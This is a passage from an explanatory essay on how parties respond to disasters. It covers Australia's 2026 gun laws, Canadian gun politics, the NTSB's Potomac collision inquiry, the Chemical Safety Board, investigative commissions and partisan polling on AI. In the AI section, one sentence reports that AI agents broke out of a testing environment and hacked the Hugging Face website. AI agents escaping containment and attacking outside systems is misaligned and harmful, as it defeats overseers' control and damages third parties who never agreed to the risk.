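Australia's parties faced a similar decision after December 14, 2025, when a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Sydney's Bondi Beach, in the country's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur. Australia's rules for passing laws had hardly changed since 1996, but Labor was now in government and the conservatives were in opposition.

The parties also disagreed about what problem the attack had exposed. The father, Sajid Akram, legally owned six guns. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to act on both guns and extremism, and said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* that the terrorists "had hate in their hearts, but they had guns in their hands". Opposition politicians blamed the government for failing to confront antisemitism over the previous two years. In the Senate debate published by OpenAustralia (2026), one opposition senator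 said that gun reforms might be important but would not fix the problem. Fatima Payman, an independent senator who had left Labor, said that the opposition leader, Sussan Ley, had offered the government unconditional support on the night of the attack and moved away from it within days.

Albanese first proposed a single bill on guns and hate speech. The Liberal–National coalition and the Greens both said they would vote against it, for different reasons, and Labor needed one of them to pass it in the Senate. According to The Star's *Australia parliament votes on tighter gun controls after Bondi shooting* (2026), the government then split the bill. The Greens supported the part on guns, and the Liberals supported a weaker version of the part on hate speech. Both bills passed on January 20, 2026. American sponsors of the rail safety bill tried to win votes by adding it to a larger package,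 but Albanese did better by splitting his bill because the combined version had united its opponents.

The gun law tightened background checks and set up a national buyback. The House passed it by 96 votes to 45, PS News reported, and the Senate by 38 to 26. The Daily Aus' *Parliament passes gun reform and hate speech bills* lists the Liberals, the Nationals and One Nation as voting against it in both chambers. Just before the final Senate vote, three independents joined the coalition in trying to send the bill to a committee for six weeks. The motion failed 33 to 29, and the three independents then voted for the bill. Their votes suggest that some objections to haste were sincere, though the coalition had demanded that Parliament return before Christmas.

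### A buyback that most states refused

The federal law couldn't make the states take part in the buyback. New South Wales, where the attack happened, had already tightened its own laws within days, limiting most owners to four guns and farmers and sporting shooters to ten. The four-gun limit would have forced Akram to give up two guns but left enough for both attackers. In August 2026 the state became the first to join the buyback, and the Australian Capital Territory followed.

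No other state has joined. The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) reports that Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory declined, while Tasmania pursued its own scheme and Western Australia had already run one in 2024. Queensland's conservative premier, David Crisafulli, said that "good people should be able to have weapons" (Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*). But Labor governed Victoria and South Australia when they declined, so party can't fully explain the refusals.

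Money is probably part of the reason. The federal government financed the 1996 buyback, but most states would have to pay half the cost of this one. The Australian Capital Territory joined only after Albanese agreed to cover 75 percent of its costs, as Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026) reported. Premiers would also have had little reason to fear a constitutional referendum, Howard's strongest threat, because Albanese had lost one on Indigenous representation in 2023.

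Even in New South Wales, agreement between the parties lasted only months. In September 2026 the state's Liberal leader, Kellie Sloane, promised to freeze the buyback during an inquiry and scrap the ownership limits for farmers and competition shooters who could show a genuine need. Farmers' representatives welcomed the promise. The police minister, Yasmin Catley, called it a "stunning backflip" and linked it to One Nation's campaign to repeal the laws, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). Catley is a political opponent, but with a state election in March 2027, Sloane does have reason to fear losing rural votes to One Nation, as the Nationals did in 1998.

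### Canada

Canada has a parliamentary system, strong party discipline and no constitutional right to own a gun, yet its parties have fought over guns for decades. After a gunman murdered 14 women at Montreal's École Polytechnique in 1989, a Conservative government passed a fairly modest law in 1991. A Liberal government went further in 1995 and required owners to register every gun, including hunting rifles. Many rural and western Canadians saw the registry as expensive and insulting, and a Conservative majority abolished it for most rifles and shotguns in 2012.

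In April 2020 a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia. Within two weeks, Justin Trudeau's Liberal government banned about 1,500 firearm models by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. The Conservatives opposed the ban, although both parties were taking COVID-19 seriously that month. In 2023 the Conservatives also voted against a law that froze handgun sales.

The Canadian cases suggest that a parliamentary system can make gun laws easy both to pass and to repeal, because each prime minister can rely on party discipline to get bills through.

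### Why these governments could act

The rules for passing a law explain much of the difference between these countries and the United States. A prime minister normally controls the lower house, and members who vote against their party can damage their careers. Neither Australia nor New Zealand requires anything close to 60 percent of a chamber to end debate.

Australia's 2026 law would have failed under the US Senate's three-fifths rule, which would have required 46 of Australia's 76 senators. Thirty-eight voted for it, and the parties had matched five absent supporters with five absent opponents. That made 43 supporters, or about 57 percent. The American background-check amendment of 2013 failed with 54 percent.

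The lack of a constitutional right to arms seems less important for getting a law passed. Australia's 1996 agreement explicitly made gun ownership a privilege, according to *Gun laws of Australia*, while the American Constitution protects a right to bear arms. But Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994, and the Supreme Court did not recognize an individual right until 2008. The 2013 amendment failed in the Senate, before any judge could consider it. The right may still matter indirectly, because it lets opponents present even a small restriction as a threat to their liberty. The right also matters more now that courts can strike down a law after it passes.

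Gun organizations in both countries were weaker than the NRA but still had political influence. Australian shooters helped to unseat a state government, and a spokeswoman for New Zealand's gun owners later wrote the country's gun law. The political system may also partly explain their weakness. A lobby that needs to win over only 41 senators has better prospects than one that has to defeat a disciplined governing party, so it may attract members and money more easily.

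That leaves the conduct of conservative leaders:

| Law | Government | Main conservative parties | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996 agreement | Conservative | For | Ban survived, but there was still no national registry in 2025 |
| New Zealand, 2019 ban | Center-left | For | Ban survived the 2026 rewrite |
| New Zealand, 2020 registry | Center-left | Against | Registry survived the 2026 rewrite |
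| Australia, 2026 gun law | Center-left | Against | One state and one territory joined the buyback |
| Canada, 1995 registry | Center-left | Against | Conservatives abolished most of it in 2012 |

All five became law or policy whatever the conservatives did, so parliamentary rules probably best explain why these governments could act at all. Conservative support mattered more to whether the other side accepted the result, and in Australia it also affected whether state governments cooperated. Howard had allies in the states, and most of them helped him even though it would lose them votes. Albanese had less to offer conservative premiers and less to threaten them with.

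This judgment rests on very few cases. The four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways. Port Arthur and Christchurch roughly share one combination, with everything in favor of reform, and the United States has the opposite one. The later laws in Australia, New Zealand and Canada add a third, in which only conservative support is missing. Nobody can observe a country with parliamentary rules and an organization like the NRA, or one with a 60-vote Senate and a conservative leader as determined as Howard. Britain, where a Conservative government banned most handguns in 1997 after the murder of 16 children and their teacher at Dunblane, only repeats the Port Arthur combination. These cases also leave out shootings that led to no law.

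### What survived

The bans on particular weapons have lasted better than the systems for keeping track of guns. Australia's governments reaffirmed the 1996 agreement in 2017, but The Australia Institute's *Australian Gun Control 29 years after Port Arthur* (2025) found that the national registry still didn't exist and that states applied other parts unevenly. The governments committed to building the registry only in December 2023, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Port Arthur massacre*. They could leave the parts they disliked undone without having to repeal them. Australians now own a record four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, though the population has also grown by about half.

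Agreement between the parties may explain why the bans lasted, but the buybacks probably helped too. Once owners have sold their semi-automatics to the government, few people have a personal reason to campaign for the old law. A registry requires paperwork from every owner, which gives them a reason to complain, and a government can abolish it by deleting a database. This difference could also matter in New South Wales, where the buyback opened on November 2 and up to 274,000 guns are eligible. If Sloane wins in March, she can lift the ownership limits, but she can't return guns that the police have already destroyed.

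## Keeping disaster investigations nonpartisan

Australia's parties disagreed about what the Bondi Beach shooting had exposed, and Parliament voted on guns before any official inquiry had reported. American legislators are usually better informed after a plane crash, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. Politicians of both parties generally accept its account, partly because rules separate the board's members from the president, the regulators and the courts. A 2025 collision over the Potomac River and the dismissal of two board members tested those rules.

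### How the NTSB's design works

Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974 so that its investigators could criticize the department freely.

The board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The U.S. Congress allowed no more than three to come from the same party and required at least three to have technical expertise, such as in safety engineering. The president's party can therefore hold a majority, but the other members can publicly dissent from a report that protects the administration. This safeguard works only when their seats are filled, and the limit doesn't require a president to nominate anyone from the other party.

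NTSB members serve five-year terms, according to the U.S. Code (2011), and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their terms end in different years, so a new president normally has to work with members a predecessor chose. Trump and Biden both nominated Jennifer Homendy, the Democrat who chairs the board, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously in 2018, 2019 and 2021, according to the NTSB. But a fired member has to sue, and the fixed term may run out before the courts decide.

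The NTSB can't write safety rules or fine anyone. If it wrote the rules, it would have to criticize itself whenever a bad rule contributed to an accident. Industries and unions also have less reason to fight over who sits on a board that can't regulate them. But regulators can ignore its advice. Since 2008 the board has recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. The FAA still hasn't done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

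Congress also barred anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Otherwise, a finding that a valve was faulty might cost its manufacturer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the manufacturer would contest the report's wording. The protection is incomplete because lawyers can still use much of the factual material that investigators collect, and a published cause can influence a settlement.

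The companies, unions and agencies involved in an accident take part in the investigation, though the board alone writes the conclusions. These groups supply engineers, pilots and mechanics who know the equipment, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They also check one another. If a manufacturer tries to blame the crew, for example, the pilots' union will probably object.

This arrangement depends on participants sharing what they know, even when it embarrasses them. After the East Palestine derailment, Homendy accused the railroad, Norfolk Southern, of abusing the arrangement by withholding information and trying to influence the findings.

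### The Potomac collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, a regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

President Trump had taken office nine days before the crash. In an early post, reprinted in The Daily Beast's *Army's Thanksgiving Flight Plans Set Off Alarm Bells*, he asked why the helicopter hadn't turned and why the control tower hadn't told it what to do. The next day, when the investigation was a day old, he offered a partisan explanation, suggesting that diversity programs under Presidents Obama and Biden had lowered the standard of air traffic controllers. When reporters asked how he knew, he cited common sense.

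A year later, the board reached quite different conclusions. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the controllers on duty were qualified, medically fit and unlikely to have been tired. The tower was below its staffing target but had enough staff that night. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, up to 12 aircraft at once, although the supervisor had people available to divide the work.

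The NTSB put the main responsibility for the midair collision over the Potomac River on the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route and failed to act on warnings about the danger. It had also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and also criticizes the Army for not monitoring how its helicopters flew.

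Trump was right on one point when he said, two days after the crash, that the helicopter had been flying too high. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a helicopter route with a 200-foot limit. But some helicopter operators wrongly believed that staying under the limit would keep them clear of airplanes, and the Black Hawk's altimeters were prone to errors that the Army hadn't recognized.

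Poor hiring doesn't explain much about this crash, since the tower had enough people that night and the controllers were found to be qualified. Someone could still argue that different recruitment would have brought the tower up to its staffing target.

The findings were also awkward to use against either party because the danger had existed under presidents of both. After a near miss in May 2013, controllers formed a group to study the helicopter routes, and the FAA rejected the group's proposal to move the route where the aircraft later collided. Controllers filed 520 safety reports connected with the airport between 2011 and 2023, when Obama, Trump and Biden were in office.

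Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information, sometimes after agreeing to, or had given incomplete answers. Investigators who worked for the FAA would have found it much harder to say so publicly.

### Two dismissals

In May 2025, while the investigation was under way, Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman. Experts couldn't remember a similar firing at the board, according to the Associated Press's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House said the decision was lawful and related to Brown's performance. Brown challenged the dismissal in court, and a legal group filed a discrimination claim on his behalf.

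On March 6, 2026, less than six weeks after the board approved its Potomac findings, Trump fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board's spokesman at the crash site. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) reported that the White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of the accusations and called his removal "a political hit job."

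If the accusations are true, they would probably meet the legal standard for removal. But the White House gave Inman no reason when it fired him, and no independent body weighed the evidence first. FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington* notes that he had recently questioned whether ADS-B In technology was ready. That doesn't explain the firing well, since the Pentagon had just publicly opposed the bill that would require the technology.

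Control of the board changed despite the party limit. Biden had left three Democrats and two Republicans. Removing Brown opened a seat that another Republican could lawfully fill, and in February 2026 the Senate confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines safety executive. Under the normal schedule, Trump would have had to wait for a Democrat's term to end. Inman's dismissal then left two members from each party and gave Trump another seat to fill.

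The firings probably did not change the Potomac report, which harshly criticizes two agencies under Trump's control. They may matter more for later investigations, because the remaining members now know that a president can fire them first and argue about the law afterward. CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House* reported that when Inman left, the board's statement thanked Trump for his "continuing support." The thanks could be ordinary politeness, but an agency that might have to criticize the administration in its next report has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel.

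In August the NTSB (2026) announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, would retire. Ryan (2026) noted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three members unless another took a seat before October 2. The board needs three for a quorum, so one more departure would then stop it from approving reports.

### From findings to legislation

The FAA made some changes without waiting for Congress. It restricted helicopter flights near the airport and told controllers not to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But in September 2026 the NTSB was still dissatisfied with how the FAA had responded to a third of the 33 recommendations it had received, according to *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026).

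The main dispute in Congress was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast theirs through ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry the receiver. The NTSB estimated that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. Military aircraft were also allowed to fly without broadcasting, as the Black Hawk did that night.

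Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the ROTOR Act to require the receivers and narrow the military's exemption. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025 with the Pentagon's support. The Pentagon withdrew that support the following February, a day before the House vote. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act* quotes its objections to the bill's cost and "operational security risks." House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short, 264 to 133.

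AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reported that Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House Transportation Committee, opposed the bill because it addressed only some of the NTSB's recommendations and tied aviation to one technology. He and Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote a rival bill, the ALERT Act, with the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee. The NTSB said in February that the ALERT Act fell short of its recommendations. After House members amended the bill, the NTSB said the new version would address the recommendations, and the House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10.

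Cruz and Cantwell still objected, as did many of the victims' families. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* quotes the families' warning that the technology in the House bill wasn't ready for the market, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to delay.

Each bill had leading sponsors from both parties. Members who disagreed over the bills still treated the NTSB as an authority on what had happened, and the House rewrote its bill to satisfy the board. But investigators can't decide how much the Pentagon should spend on receivers or how much secrecy a training flight needs.

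The Army's own investigation added pressure in October when it found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management," as quoted in Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reported that House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle on November 17 to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but were still negotiating over military aviation. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reported that Cantwell demanded that military aircraft in shared airspace meet the same standards as everyone else. The negotiators had no bill text yet, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*.

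The Army then planned to resume training flights near the airport before the new safeguards were in place. It postponed the flights after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and in early December Congress still hadn't settled the military provisions, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Nearly two years after the crash, the House and Senate have passed different bills.

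### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress modeled the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board on the NTSB, but the chemical board has fewer defenders. Congress created it in 1990 because existing agencies weren't investigating chemical accidents well enough. Both boards have five seats and five-year terms, and their members can be removed only for cause. Neither board can regulate, and the conclusions of both are barred from use in damages suits. But Congress set no limit on how many of the chemical board's members may come from one party.

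Vacancies have been a bigger problem than one-party control. The board had only one member for more than a year after May 2020. Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* quotes Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Washington Democrat, as saying that three of the board's five seats were empty in May 2026.

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the National Transportation Safety Board's. Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to eliminate the chemical board's funding. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that he argued in his 2027 budget that the board "duplicates more than adequate capabilities in the Environmental Protection Agency."

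Several agencies may visit the same ruined plant, but the EPA and the workplace safety regulator mostly look for violations of existing rules. Jordan Barab, a former official at the workplace regulator, said in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that the board looks for causes the rules may not cover, such as fatigue or poor maintenance. The board can also criticize the regulators, and earlier in 2026 it called the administration's plan to loosen chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards." The EPA could hardly take over that role, because the rules are its own.

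On May 26, 2026, a tank failed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board opened an investigation within a day. The following week, a House committee took up a proposal to cut the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Former board members warned that a cut of more than 40 percent would slow the investigation. The Republican-controlled committee instead approved about $14 million.

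Congress has refused every request to abolish the board. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026), an article in the progressive outlet Truthout, cites a poll in which 82 percent of Trump supporters wanted stronger federal protection from toxic pollution. The conflict is therefore more between the White House and Congress than between the parties. But the committee's figure for 2027 still needed approval from both chambers and the president, and Congress was negotiating over federal funding in early December. A president who can't close the board can also weaken it without a vote by leaving seats empty.

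### The 9/11 Commission

When no permanent board covers a disaster, Congress or the president has to create a temporary commission. The best-known success is the 9/11 Commission, which examined whether American officials could have prevented the attacks, a question Congress had left aside in 2001.

The Bush administration at first opposed an outside inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Victims' families campaigned for one, and Congress created the commission in November 2002. It had five Republicans and five Democrats, none of them in office. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, chaired it, with Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, as vice chair. A subpoena needed either the agreement of both men or six votes, so neither party could issue one alone.

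The arrangement nearly broke down in April 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft testified that a barrier between intelligence officers and criminal investigators had hampered the government before the attacks. He blamed a 1995 memo by Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic member of the commission who had been a senior official under President Clinton. Some Republicans in Congress wanted her to resign, but Kean defended her and she stayed.

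All ten members signed the report that July. It came out during a presidential campaign, and the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, quickly endorsed its recommendations. Bush was more cautious but soon moved toward them. This campaign gave both candidates a reason to support the same advice, whereas the 2002 campaign had prolonged the homeland security dispute.

In December 2004 Congress passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism center, as the commission had recommended. The vote was 89–2 in the Senate and 336–75 in the House. The commission had also urged Congress to reorganize its own committees, which Congress was less willing to do. A year later, the former commissioners gave the government five failing grades and twelve Ds for its progress on their recommendations.

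### Was unanimity worth the omissions?

The 9/11 commissioners wrote in their report's preface that their aim was not "to assign individual blame." They described the government's failures without identifying which officials had failed most, and critics thought this was how the commissioners had managed to agree. The essayist Benjamin DeMott, writing in Harper's in 2004, called the report a fraud because it laid out damaging facts about Bush and other leaders without judging them.

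Ernest May, a historian who helped write the report, conceded part of this in 2005. He thought the report was probably too balanced, and recalled that the drafters had offset criticism of each administration with praise that was not always deserved.

Kean and Hamilton replied in their 2006 book, *Without Precedent*, that a commission of five Republicans and five Democrats would have split if it had tried to decide whether Clinton or Bush was more to blame. It would have produced two reports, and Congress could have ignored both. They argued that agreeing on a detailed account of events let readers reach their own judgments.

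The reply is persuasive about the law, which would have been much harder to pass with a divided commission, but less so about accountability, because readers can't discipline officials. In 2005, the CIA's inspector general recommended that the agency consider holding individual officials responsible for failures before the September 11 attacks, and the agency's director declined.

The Potomac report suggests that investigators can be blunt without assigning personal guilt. The NTSB named the FAA's decisions as the cause without asking which administration was worse. The 9/11 Commission had a harder task, because presidents had made the most important decisions, and one of those presidents was running for re-election.

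### Commissions that divided or never began

| Commission | Membership | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | Five Republicans, five Democrats | Unanimous report in July 2004, major law that December |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry | Six chosen by Democratic leaders, four by Republican leaders | Divided 6–4 in January 2011 |
| January 6 (proposed) | Five chosen by each party | Passed the House 252–175, failed cloture 54–35 |
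| COVID-19 (proposed) | Varied between bills | Never created |

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission investigated the 2008 financial collapse. Its six Democratic appointees blamed weak regulation and reckless behavior by financial firms. Three of the four Republican appointees put more weight on causes common to many countries, such as a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed the American government's housing policies.

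The uneven membership allowed the majority to publish a report without winning over any Republican. The subject also made agreement unlikely. Congress had already passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, and most Republicans had opposed it. Accepting that deregulation had caused the crisis would have meant accepting much of the argument for a law they wanted to repeal. This resembles solution aversion, although the commissioners may have held different economic views all along.

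The proposed commission on the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol failed even though its seats would have been split evenly between the parties. A Democrat and a Republican negotiated the bill, which copied much of the 9/11 Commission's model, including shared control over subpoenas. The House passed it in May 2021 with 35 Republican votes. In the Senate, it won a clear majority but fell six votes short of the 60 needed to end debate.

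Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell argued that existing investigations were enough. His party also had an electoral reason to oppose a new inquiry, which would have kept attention on Trump shortly before the 2022 midterms. House Democrats then created a select committee. Speaker Nancy Pelosi rejected two of the House Republican leader's nominees, he withdrew the others, and the only Republicans who served were two critics of Trump. The committee gathered extensive evidence, but most Republican leaders dismissed it as partisan from the start.

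A COVID-19 commission seemed to have better prospects because the pandemic had spanned a Republican and a Democratic administration, so both parties had failures to expose. In March 2022 the Senate health committee voted 20 to 2 for a bill that included a commission. Congress enacted much of that bill in December but left out the commission. Republicans and Democrats in the House later published rival accounts of the pandemic.

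### What successful commissions have in common

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama compared several dozen national security commissions. He found that those created in response to a crisis were more likely to bring about reform. He also argued that commissions have a kind of credibility that ordinary committees lack, because respected people from both parties endorse the same proposals. A politician who adopts those proposals runs less risk of seeming to give in to the other side.

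A crisis creates pressure for new laws as well as for commissions, so it is hard to tell how much of the reform would have happened without a commission. The timing suggests that the 9/11 Commission mattered. Congress did not reorganize the intelligence agencies in the almost three years between the attacks and the commission's report, but did so within five months of the report.

Tama studied only commissions that existed, so his comparison can't explain why others were never created. The January 6 case suggests that a party will resist an inquiry when it expects to suffer most of the damage. After 9/11, neither party could be sure it would suffer more than the other, because Clinton had been president for most of the years when al-Qaeda grew and Bush was president when it attacked.

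Shared blame did not produce a commission on COVID-19, however, and may even have given each party something to hide. The 9/11 families pressed for a commission until the White House relented, but no group representing the pandemic's victims gained comparable influence. A pandemic commission would also have had to examine masks, school closures and vaccine mandates, on which governors and members of Congress were still campaigning. The NTSB could investigate the Potomac collision without anyone's permission because Congress had given it that duty decades earlier, before anyone knew whom the findings would embarrass.

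## What polls show about party differences over AI, 2024 to 2026

So far, Republicans and Democrats have divided less clearly over artificial intelligence (AI) than they did over COVID-19. In 2026, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and similar shares of each expected it to harm the country. But Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. Since 2024, Democrats have also lost confidence in the government and the companies responsible for AI, while Republicans have gained some.

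In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Polls from before and after the breach give an early indication of whether a serious AI accident unites or divides voters.

### How to measure a partisan gap

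A single poll can show that the parties disagree about AI, but showing that they are moving apart requires asking the same question at least twice, because a small change in wording can shift the answers as much as a real event. Two polls about the pace of AI, for example, used different wording. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a February Pew survey in which 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a September poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. That poll was by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago.

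The two polls don't show whether concern about the speed of AI changed after the breach. Their overall results look similar, but Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75 percent told Pew that AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll.

The gap also has to be larger than its sampling error. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, as reported by Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Suppose the pollster interviewed 900 people from each party. The margin of error on the 22-point gap, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is:

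1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 900 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points

The real margin of error is larger because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. In an April poll, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,198 Democrats and 882 Republicans, including independents who leaned toward each party, with margins of 3.8 and 4.3 points. If the September poll was similar, the margin on the gap was a little over 5 points. The true gap was probably between 17 and 27 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

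It takes more evidence to show that a gap has grown than to show that it exists. If an earlier poll of the same size had found a gap of 15 points, the apparent increase of 7 points would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points, because both gaps are uncertain.

People can also change parties, which can widen the gap even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Pollsters can address this by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 of about 1,300 respondents took part in both. Annenberg had recorded respondents' party in an earlier survey.

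Finally, "concern about AI" combines several separate opinions. A Republican might fear AI, want stricter rules, oppose slowing AI development unless China does too, and distrust Democrats to write the rules. The table therefore groups polls by question. Its figures for concern in 2025 come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and its Fox News figures come from Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The polls' sponsors are research centers and news organizations, not groups that campaign on AI.

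| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Poll | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worry** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 adults |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC, via Pointer, September 2026 | Adults |
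| **Rules** | | | | |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News, via Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 voters |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults |
| **Trade-offs** | | | | |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News, via Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 voters |
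| **Trust** | | | | |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | Pew, via Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Pew, via Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults |

### Worry about AI

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned fell from 59 to 50 percent among Republicans and rose from 46 to 51 percent among Democrats.

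The national figure fell only from 52 to 50 percent in those two years because the changes in the two parties nearly canceled out. It was back at 52 percent in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). That figure is consistent with either the parties still being level or a wide gap between them. Comparisons with 2021 are rougher because the question described AI differently that year (Pew Research Center, 2026).

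Republicans' concern about AI fell at some point between August 2023 and June 2025. President Trump's support for the AI industry may have reassured them, though he was out of office for most of that time. A Fox News poll suggests that Democrats' concern was still growing at the end of 2025. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years to 63 percent, and the share among Democrats had risen 10 points, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

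The parties differ more about some of AI's potential harms than others. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for privacy, and 66 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans expected it to be bad for children's safety online. The gap was much wider on the environment, where 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about environmental protection long before AI, and some of them may be basing their answers on those existing views.

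How much people use AI seems to be a better guide than their party to whether they expect it to turn out badly. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent thought its impact on the country would be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. That 25-point difference is five times the gap between the parties. People who already dislike AI may avoid using it, so these figures don't show that using AI makes people like it.

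### Support for rules

Views on AI regulation differ more by party than by how much people use AI. In Annenberg's polling, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little, while non-users were 8 points more likely than heavy users to say so.

The gap hadn't grown since the spring, when 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans gave this answer. It may have narrowed by 2 points, but each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The share of Republicans who thought the government was doing about the right amount fell from 38 to 31 percent.

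Part of the gap probably has little to do with AI, because Republicans are generally warier of regulation. Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), and found that attitudes toward using and governing AI depended partly on how much people valued individualism and equality. If that is right, some disagreement about AI rules would exist even if party leaders never mentioned them. The Republican majority for more regulation is also more notable, because those respondents were going against their party's usual preference.

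The gap is much smaller in the Fox News poll, at 6 points, about the size of the poll's sampling error. Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, without mentioning what protection would require, while Annenberg asked directly about government regulation. A legislator who relied only on the Fox question would overestimate Republican support for a particular bill.

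Advocacy groups report even broader agreement in their polls. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, found that 81 percent of likely voters in competitive House districts preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8 percent wanted no regulation. Few people would choose no regulation for any powerful technology, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

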